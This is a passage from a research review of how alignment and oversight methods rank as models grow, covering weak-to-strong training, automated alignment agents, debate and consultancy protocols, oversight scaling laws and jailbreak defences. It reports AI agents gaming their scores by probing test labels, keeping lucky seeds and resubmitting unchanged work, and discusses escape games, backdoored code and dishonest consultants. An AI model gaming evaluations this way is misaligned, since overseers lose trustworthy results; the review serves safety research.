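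Lang and colleagues take the opposite approach. Their student learns to predict which questions it can answer, then trains on its own answers to those and on adjusted weak labels for the rest. This method beat all six alternatives on all three datasets at both capability gaps. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) similarly retrains the student on the examples it is most confident about. Its method beat plain weak-to-strong training across ten pairs of models.

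The two methods with the steadiest leads, the trust function and Lang's selective training, have an advantage over plain fine-tuning and the confidence loss because they learn from correct labels, either on related datasets or, for the chess trust function, on other puzzles from the same source. That is reasonable if people can check some easier cases, but it makes the supervision stronger than in the original setup. AI agents have since searched for better methods in that setup, and the retests of those methods on larger models are separate evidence.

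### What theory predicts about wider gaps

A student that reproduced its supervisor's labels perfectly would also reproduce every mistake. Any improvement has to come from labels the student fails to fit. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* makes this precise for a simplified student:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's, and each model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the correct answers. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. This bound assumes that the student can represent the correct answers, that it can learn any blend of two functions it can learn separately, and that it fits the weak labels as closely as it can.

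On this account, a wider gap helps when a stronger student represents the task well but cannot easily fit the supervisor's mistakes. Burns saw signs of this, since larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. A wider gap hurts when the student can fit the mistakes too, because misfit then shrinks towards zero. The result does not guarantee that forcing the student to disagree more, as the confidence loss does, will help, because the student is then no longer simply finding the best fit. Forced disagreement failed on BoolQ, for example.

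Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, report that a student copies its supervisor's errors when they involve features that the supervisor lacks and the student represents strongly. A measure of this overlap, which needs no correct labels, tracked weak-to-strong performance in experiments with 52 language models. A supervisor's accuracy alone therefore does not fully predict how much its student will learn, and *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) develops this into a way of choosing between supervisors.

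Other results depend on why the supervisor is weak. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, study a simple model in which error falls at some rate as the supervisor gets more data. No student can improve that rate if the supervisor is tuned as well as possible, but a student of the right size with the right settings can always improve it if the supervisor's errors come mostly from oversensitivity to its training sample. Experiments with badly tuned supervisors could therefore make weak-to-strong training look more promising than it would be with well-tuned ones.

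Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, are more pessimistic. In their model, the supervisor and the untrained student each have their own biases. Training on weak labels then leaves an error that no amount of data can remove, even if the student rewrites the labels first. A third, idealized procedure avoids the error, but they consider it impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

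Results also depend on the number of weak labels. Burns noted that with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. In reward modelling with large capability gaps, accuracy often peaked and began to fall before the student had seen all the data once. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that an intermediate number of labels is best, and cites experiments in which adding more eventually eliminated the gain, even between models far apart in ability. If every student gets the same number of weak labels, training may therefore stop near the peak for one pair of models and well past it for another. That alone could change the ranking of methods that overfit at different rates.

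## Methods found by automated researchers and retested on larger models

AI agents can now search for alignment methods by trying hundreds of ideas on small models and ranking them by score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect agents' research to contain systematic errors that are harder to spot than human errors, even when the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. They add that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans, and that these methods may not work on models that surpass humans.

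Two Anthropic studies from 2026 took methods that automated researchers had found and tested them on larger models. Each study retested one selected method without the methods it had competed against. The results are therefore evidence about whether a method's effect persists in larger models, but they do not test whether the ranking of methods holds.

### The April search

Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem, with two small Qwen models as teacher and student. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning four published methods, and the Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days.

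The PGR of 0.97 probably overstates the best method's performance somewhat. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the PGR each time, so the test set also guided their search. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score highest, and used it to train the next model. Agents also worked out the labels of individual test examples by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose.

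The best method's success was not just luck, because it also worked on new data. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding datasets, changing only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the human-tuned baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers before any fine-tuning, which were much weaker on code.

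The two methods kept their order on both new datasets. However, changing the task, rather than the model size, reversed another ranking. An agent's method outscored every human-tuned method on chat but lost to the best human-tuned method on code.

### How the EM Posterior method works

The method that Wen and colleagues later tried on a production model is called EM Posterior. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. It treats the teacher's labels as evidence about the right answer, to be weighed against the student's own opinion:

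1. Ask the untrained student whether answer A or answer B is better, using several prompt templates and both orders of the answers. Each time, record the margin, log p(A) − log p(B). Three templates and two orders give six margins.
2. For each example, note the teacher's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether they agree with the teacher's label.
3. Use these features to estimate how often the teacher picks A when A is really better and when B is really better. The true answers are unknown, so the method chooses the estimates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
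4. Combine the two opinions with Bayes' rule, which makes the probability that A is better proportional to P(teacher's label if A is better) × P(A is better, judging by the student's margins).
5. Train the student on the resulting probabilities. Then repeat the estimates with the trained student's predictions, for two rounds in all.

EM Posterior can correct the teacher only where the student's margins already clearly favor the option the teacher rejected. Suppose that, on a certain kind of example, the teacher picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better, and that it has picked B on one such example. If the student's margins give A a probability of 0.8, A scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and B scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. A ends up with a probability of 0.67, so the method overrules the teacher. If the margins give A only 0.55, A ends up with 0.38 and the method keeps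 the teacher's label.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

That condition did not hold for Claude Sonnet 4, where the method's half-point gain was within the noise. Wen and colleagues report that the model's margins on production data were too small to correct many labels. They suspect their prompt failed to elicit the model's knowledge because it only allowed a choice of A or B in a single token. Letting the model reason first, or comparing the probabilities it gives to longer continuations, might produce clearer preferences.

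The trial tested only one method, which the technical report identifies as EM Posterior, one of the top ideas. Anthropic's own summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the best, which gives the impression that the 0.97 method failed. Another method in the report reached 0.93 by using the student's internal activity instead of its A-or-B answers, so weak margins might not have affected it in the same way.

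Retesting more of the top methods would still have missed any that failed on the small models. Wen and colleagues note that ideas involving reinforcement learning or in-context learning (learning from examples in the prompt) mostly failed in their search because the models were too limited. They think such ideas might work on more capable models.

### Ten alignment failures, ten larger models

In August, Chen and colleagues had five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work on each of ten alignment failures. To score a method, they measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean. A method therefore scored zero if results on even one benchmark did not improve. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced general capability.

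For the retest, they took the leading methods for each failure, chose the one that did best on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and applied it to a larger model. The figures below are from an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). The share of the gap closed is for the small model.

| Failure | Methods proposed | Gap closed | Small model | Larger model | Size ratio |
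|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 |
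| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 |

On all ten larger models, the selected method kept its gain over the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues also ran Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model talks with the model under test to try to draw out the bad behaviour. In the audit, the trained larger models were at least as safe as the untrained ones, and usually safer. The audit is stronger evidence than the benchmark because it played no part in choosing the methods.

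Four of the ten pairs, including the widest one, from Llama to Phi, change model family as well as size. The methods' persistence is more impressive because it held across both changes, but the effect of size alone is harder to isolate.

On the small models, the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which 28 researchers had proposed ideas. Chen and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on the larger models.

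Even on the small models, the order near the top was uncertain. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
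| Selected method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came between the worst and middling methods. On deception, the selected method was no safer than the middling one. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to show whether the improvement levels off. If it does, the top methods could easily change places on a larger model, but choosing the wrong one would make little difference.

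### Why the best of 150 looks better than it is

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their winning scores are biased upwards, because the method with the highest measured score is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Suppose 150 methods would each close 50% of the gap on average, but chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will typically be about 63%, although that method is no better than the rest. Real methods differ in quality, which usually makes the inflation smaller.

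The winning method's score on the small model is partly luck, so it will tend to fall when researchers retrain the method on a larger model, even if size makes no difference. A rival that was unlucky the first time may then overtake the winner, a reversal that would also have appeared in a rerun on the small model. To separate luck from the effect of scale, researchers can first rerun the finalists on the small model with new seeds and use those scores for the comparison.

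The held-out benchmark partly serves this purpose. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on this benchmark, so the gains were not just luck. But Chen and colleagues also used the benchmark to choose which method to retest, which slightly inflates that method's small-model score on it. The gain could therefore appear to shrink on larger models even if it did not.

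Agents can make the inflation worse by resubmitting the same work in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 methods and flagged 39 for cheating, 26 of them because the agent had rerun an unchanged method. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of case studies from the research group Arcadia Impact, describes similar behaviour. One agent decided that its score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row. In another run, with a noisy AI judge, all the agents ended up resubmitting the same work.

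Repeating the whole search does not remove the inflation either, because each run's result is still the best of many scores. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average over several runs, close to the 82% in the main run, which suggests that the search is reliable.

### Searching directly on larger models

Chen and colleagues also ran week-long searches on two much larger models, GLM-4 with 32 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, using twelve agents for each. They used Petri to score every submission on ten kinds of harm. The score was the share of the ten on which the model improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the gap closed on those. The best accepted submissions scored 21.61 on GLM-4 and 38.66 on Qwen2.5. The scores are not comparable, because the models come from different families and each score is relative to its own untrained model.

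Many submissions competed at each size, but Chen and colleagues report no scores for the small-model winners on either model. Those scores would have directly measured the regret from relying on a small-model search. Wen and colleagues had warned in April that ideas found on small models might do worse than ideas found directly on large ones.

A limit on refusing harmless requests also strongly affected which submission won these searches. On the 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues rejected the highest-scoring submission, which reached 48.02, for refusing too much. Of the 73 rejections on that model, 69 involved this limit. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the winner met the limit by only 0.001 on a ten-point scale, so a slightly worse measurement would have disqualified it. A comparison across model sizes would need to apply the same limit at each size, because a stricter limit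 on the larger model could by itself change the winner.

The last trial used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. It could change only the training data, not the training method. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The real shortfall may be larger than 7 percentage points, because the same audit guided the search and 65% was the best of more than 50 scores.

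This trial did not test a ranking from smaller models either, since it compared the solutions only on the Opus checkpoint. It does suggest that when a search needs only a few dozen attempts, researchers may be able to run it on the model they want to align instead of relying on such a ranking.

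## Debate and rival oversight protocols as the judge grows weaker

Training on weak labels leaves the supervisor's mistakes in the labels and relies on the student not to copy them. Oversight protocols try to reduce those mistakes by having stronger models help a weak judge before it decides. Researchers usually rank protocols by how often the judge reaches the right answer. In one experiment, that ranking changed as the judge fell further behind the models it oversaw.

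The baseline is direct question answering, in which the judge answers alone. In consultancy, one model stronger than the judge argues for an answer, and the judge can question the model. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

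Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a side, on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In disagreement resolution, two consultant models that disagree can instead switch answers. They read each other's reasoning, list the points of conflict, and decide whether to keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. The judge then reads their final positions and can still reject an answer they agree on.

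### Disagreement resolution against debate

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, introduced disagreement resolution and compared it with debate. They used hard multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks (GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam) and kept 620 on which two consultants disagreed and exactly one was right. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B served as judges. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

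| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 |
| Two consultants who never interact | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 |
| Stronger consultant's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate with both pairs of consultants, but it beat two separate consultants only with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2.

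Jiang and colleagues tested whether the judge's ability mattered by adding GPT-4 as a third judge for the GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 pair. They ranked the three judges on each benchmark by how well each did alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges.

This reversal seems to come from the GPT-4 results. Disagreement resolution led debate by an average of 7.3 points with Gemma and 1.3 with GPT-4o-mini. If the three published figures are simple averages over the benchmarks, disagreement resolution must have trailed debate by about 9 points with GPT-4.

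Jiang and colleagues excluded the pair of GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 from this analysis because the judges showed no significant difference in ability on that pair's questions. Disagreement resolution won all six comparisons for that pair, by 8.0 to 27.5 points, so the evidence for a reversal comes from one other pair of consultants.

A model's accuracy without help is also a poor measure of how well it judges debates. On the GPQA questions for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma both scored 22.8% alone, about what guessing among four options would give. When they judged debates, GPT-4o-mini scored 69.2% and Gemma 46.8%. Disagreement resolution led by 8.0 points with GPT-4o-mini and 27.5 with Gemma, which fits the claim that it helps most when the judge struggles to follow a debate.

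### Where the order flips

The accuracy formula of Jiang and colleagues shows when the ranking should reverse. A discussion can end with both consultants right (probability T), both wrong (F), or still in disagreement (D). Let q be the judge's chance of picking the right side of a dispute, and assume it is the same under both protocols. Ignoring the small chance that the judge rejects an agreed answer or picks a third option,

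accuracy with debate = q

accuracy with disagreement resolution = T + qD

Since D = 1 − T − F, disagreement resolution wins when T + q(1 − T − F) > q, which simplifies to

q < T / (T + F)

If T is 0.5 and F is 0.25, the threshold is 0.67. A judge who settles 60% of disputes correctly would score 65% with disagreement resolution and 60% with debate. A judge who settles 80% correctly would score 70% with disagreement resolution and 80% with debate.

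The threshold is the share of the consultants' agreements that are correct, so it doesn't depend on the judge. If the consultants agree on wrong answers more often than right ones, the threshold falls below 0.5, and even a judge who flips a coin does better with debate.

In the experiments, the consultants almost always agreed. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, only 12 of 619 discussions ended in disagreement, so it matters little whether q is the same under both protocols. GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the other 607. Accuracy with disagreement resolution was therefore almost equal to the threshold. For GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, the threshold was about 0.67 on GPQA, 0.65 on SuperGPQA and only 0.38 on Humanity's Last Exam.

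The formula treats the weakest possible judge as one that guesses at random, but the real judges' accuracy with debate was below 50% in 7 of the 12 combinations of judge, benchmark and consultant pair, and averaged 49.2%. Much of the lead for disagreement resolution therefore comes from how little these judges gained from debate.

The choice of questions can also change how the protocols rank. Sonnet 4 was right more often than GPT-4o in the original sample, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions where each consultant was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution then won 11 of 12 comparisons. When GPT-4o-mini judged GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 on SuperGPQA, disagreement resolution went from 3.6 points behind to 9.0 points ahead with the same judge and consultants. Jiang and colleagues did not report this check for GPT-4, the judge that seems to cause the reversal.

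### Debate against consultancy and the unaided judge

Earlier experiments gave the judge less information rather than less ability. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, let the debaters read a short story that the judge could not see. The debaters could show the judge verified quotes. Judge accuracy, in percent, was:

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
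|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Human | 60 | 78 | 88 |

The protocols ranked in the same order for both kinds of judge. When Khan and colleagues made the stronger models more persuasive, judges became more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy, so debate's lead grew. These results may reflect the judges' access to evidence more than the arguments they read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that Khan's judges did better with the quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together.

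Kenton and colleagues tested four judges on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and consultant. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. On tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, though, the order of debate and direct question answering changed twice as the judge improved:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037).
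- Gemini 1.0 Pro, roughly as capable as GPT-3.5, showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, did better alone.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. Debate may therefore help most when the debaters are moderately stronger than the judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a looser form of debate to produce reward labels. One model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

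They scored the labels by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that approves everything can still have high plain accuracy. Qwen3.5-122B solves 73.7% of the coding problems alone, so a judge that approved all its solutions would be about 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.42.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Debate's lead in macro-F1 |
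|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |

Debate either clearly led or roughly tied with its rivals, so the ranking never clearly reversed. The size of the capability gap does not explain when debate led and when it tied. On code, debate had no effect across the 13-point gap between Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, but it helped across the 8.5-point gap between Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B. The gain from debate in the second case fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt but remained significant.

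Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge also checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge. Judges checked less when there was a critic. In the transcripts reviewed, gpt-oss-20B verified the solution in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the two with the widest gaps used a different task from the other three.

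A single critique gave almost all of debate's benefit, and further rebuttals added no measurable improvement. This finding applies only to labelling answers. None of these experiments trained a model on the judge's verdicts, and such training could change how the debaters argue.

### Scaling laws for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capability gap. Up to 14 models played overseer and opponent in four games. The overseer had to identify a hidden killer in Mafia, judge a debate, find a backdoor in code, or stop a simulated AI from escaping in Wargames. Each model received an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role in each game:

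P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

Engels and colleagues then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability, measured by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. More capable models were better debate judges but no better at winning debates against a judge. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the attacker much more than the overseer, so the advantage shifts from the overseer to the attacker as both models get stronger.

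They also estimated how often nested oversight would succeed. In this setup, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and the process succeeds only if every step does. With a total gap of 400 Elo points and the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

These figures cannot be used to rank the protocols, because each game is a different task with a different baseline. Random guessing succeeds half the time in Debate but almost never in the other games, so Debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance. Success generally falls as the gap widens, but Debate levels off near 50% because of this baseline. Testing whether the ranking changes with the gap would require running several protocols on the same questions at each gap.

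### Whether judge accuracy is the right metric

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy measures the wrong thing. Suppose a model chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. If the model is usually truthful, the judge will usually be right, even though there is no oversight at all. They propose measuring how much a protocol rewards an agent for telling the truth:

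agent score difference = log p_true − log p_false

p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an agent argues for it, and p_false is the same probability for the false answer. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. If the judge always believes the agent, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0.

In their own experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested protocols on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Debate ranked first, followed by the unaided judge, a single one-sided argument, and consultancy, both by agent score difference and by a measure of judge accuracy. The two measures are not independent, though, because the accuracy calculation uses the agent score difference to estimate how often agents would argue for the truth. With only one judge, they also could not test whether the order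 depends on the judge's ability.

In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the ranking of open consultancy and open debate depended on the metric. When the stronger model chose which answer to defend, it was right on 71–88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Across all questions, judges were generally at least as accurate with open consultancy as with open debate, in which a second model argues against the chosen answer. On the questions where the stronger model chose wrongly, judges were much more accurate with open debate.

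Consultancy's overall accuracy therefore rises relative to debate's as the stronger model improves. Suppose that, compared with consultancy, open debate lowers the judge's accuracy by 10 points when the model is right and raises it by 30 points when the model is wrong. Debate then has higher overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 75% of the time. A better model could reverse the ranking even if debate remained just as good at exposing the model's mistakes.

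In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off with human judges. They had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from a GPT-4 model that was right 75% of the time. Showing people arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Recchia and colleagues argue that a protocol should beat deferring to the model. With GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, disagreement resolution failed that test. Always taking Sonnet 4's first answer would have been about 8 points more accurate, though a judge would have to know in advance that Sonnet 4 was the better consultant.

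The objection to judge accuracy applies especially to disagreement resolution, because the judge accepts nearly every answer the consultants agree on. A dishonest consultant would mainly have to persuade the other consultant, and GPT-4o was easy to persuade. It switched to the other model's answer in 86% of its moves, including 36% in which it gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason reliably, so their results do not show whether disagreement resolution would still beat debate with weak judges if one consultant tried to deceive.

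## Adversarial training and jailbreak defences across model size

Jailbreak defences have to work against someone who is trying to beat them, whereas the oversight experiments mostly assumed that the stronger models would follow the protocol's rules. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers score a defence by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that still work, so a ranking of defences depends on the attacks as well as on the model. The main study of robustness across model sizes tests only one defence, while studies that compare several defences mostly use models of similar size.

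### How the defences work

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Developers attack the model, collect the attacked prompts and train the model to respond correctly to them. They usually repeat this for several rounds, with new attacks aimed at the updated model. The other common defences leave the model's weights alone:

- A system prompt is standing text placed before the user's message. It can remind the model to refuse harmful requests however they are worded, or show it an example of a refusal.
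- In paraphrasing, a language model rewrites the user's message before the main model reads it, in the hope of breaking a carefully worded attack.
- Filters block messages or answers. Some look for suspicious words, some reject text that a language model finds very improbable, and others are separate models trained to recognise harmful content.
- Activation steering changes the numbers inside the model while it processes a prompt.

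To steer a model towards refusal, researchers average its internal activity on harmful prompts that it refuses, and subtract the average on harmful prompts that it answers. The result is a vector v, which they add to the activity h during use:

new activity = h + λv

A larger λ makes the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sets λ separately for each prompt and adds a second vector that steers the model back towards answering harmless prompts.

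### Size without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters on six classification tasks, and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion on four of them. The tasks were spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. Each attack added a short string, chosen at random or by a search, to the prompt, and succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Classification makes it clear whether an attack worked, and even very small models can do most of these tasks.

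Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. Size made no visible difference on the word-length task. Among the Qwen models, size seemed to help on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

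In a seventh task, safety-trained Qwen models had to refuse harmful requests, and their robustness rose steadily with size. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training, since they found that larger models learn more from each adversarial example.

Small chat models can also look robust because they don't understand the attack. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 models of 135 million to 5 billion parameters from 15 families in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* Model size had almost no correlation with average attack success (0.11), but larger models were more vulnerable to two of the more elaborate attacks (correlations of 0.44 and 0.50). The smallest models often failed to understand a complicated attack and gave an irrelevant answer. A defence tested on such a model has few successful attacks to stop, so the ranking of defences there may be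 mostly noise.

### Fewer examples but more compute

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to create 200 new examples, then trained it on 1,000 examples drawn from the attacked and clean data. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model ten times larger that needs half as many examples still uses five times the compute. The larger model therefore ranks first on examples needed but second on compute. The better measure depends on whether a developer is short of adversarial examples or GPUs.

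A third option is to measure adversarial training as a share of pretraining compute. Every Pythia model was pretrained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute also grows in proportion to model size. Larger models should therefore look roughly as good on this measure as they do by number of adversarial examples.

Part of the larger models' advantage per example may come from the experimental design. The largest Pythia model trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, and the attacks grew from 8 to 64 search steps over each run. By the fifth round, the largest model was training against 64-step attacks, while the smallest faced attacks of about 13 steps. Larger models also often started out more robust. Models of different sizes improved at similar rates when each was measured from its own starting point.

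Which model size benefited most also depended on the attack used for testing. After training on attack strings at the end of the prompt, larger models resisted attacks better than small ones when the string appeared slightly earlier, but no size resisted reliably when it appeared at the start. Training on random strings helped small models more. The success rate of the stronger, search-based attack against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models improved less.

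### When attacker and defender both spend more

Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate on a single input after different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a straight line with slope s means that

attack compute needed = k × (defence compute)^s

With a slope of 1, the attack success rate stays the same when both sides double their compute. The slope was below 1 at every size tested, so the attacker gains when both double. If the slope were 0.5, for example, an attacker would need only 41% more compute to keep the same success rate after the defender doubled its compute. Forcing the attacker to use ten times as much compute would take a hundred times as much adversarial training.

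Increasing model size helps the defender, because the attacker needs more compute at each level of defence. Howe and colleagues project that if this trend continues, attacking sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute than defending them.

The projection is much less certain than the slopes. It extends a trend beyond about 12 billion parameters, and the main graph covers Pythia on the spam task, with the attack used in training. The slope was worse for the defender against an attack not used in training. The projection also compares the compute needed to attack one input with the compute needed to train the model, which a developer spends once for all future attacks. An attacker may need only one success, though, so equal compute would not mean that the two sides were evenly matched.

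These results compare model sizes under one defence, adversarial training. They are good evidence that it keeps working as models grow, but they do not show whether a filter or a system prompt would work better at any size.

### Several defences on several models

Zhao and colleagues compared seven defences that need no retraining of the model, on three models of similar size. The table gives the average share of attacks stopped across seven kinds of attack, in percent:

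| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSteer | 91.9 | 91.7 | 85.9 |
| ROSE | 79.9 | 45.0 | 50.9 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.6 | 69.6 | 41.6 |
| Surgical | 75.7 | 40.0 | 79.0 |
| InferAligner | 71.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
| CAST | 63.4 | 42.0 | 34.1 |
| Self-CD | 55.0 | 37.6 | 31.6 |

AdaSteer, the paper's own method, came first on all three models, but a different method came second on each. Kendall's tau is 0.62 between the ranking on Llama and the ranking on either of the other models, and 0.43 between the rankings on Qwen and Gemma. If AdaSteer is excluded, someone who chose ROSE based on the Llama results would score 25 points below the best remaining method on Qwen and 28 points below it on Gemma.

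ROSE would be a poor choice even on Llama. Its win rate against the undefended model on general answer quality was only 2.8%, where 50% means no change. With ROSE and Self-CD excluded, since Self-CD did similar damage, Jailbreak Antidote is the best rival on both Llama and Qwen. On Gemma, however, the share of attacks Jailbreak Antidote stopped was 37 percentage points lower than Surgical's. These reversals come from differences between models other than size. Zhao and colleagues varied size, from 3 to 14 billion parameters within Qwen 2.5, only for AdaSteer, which improved on the undefended model at every size.

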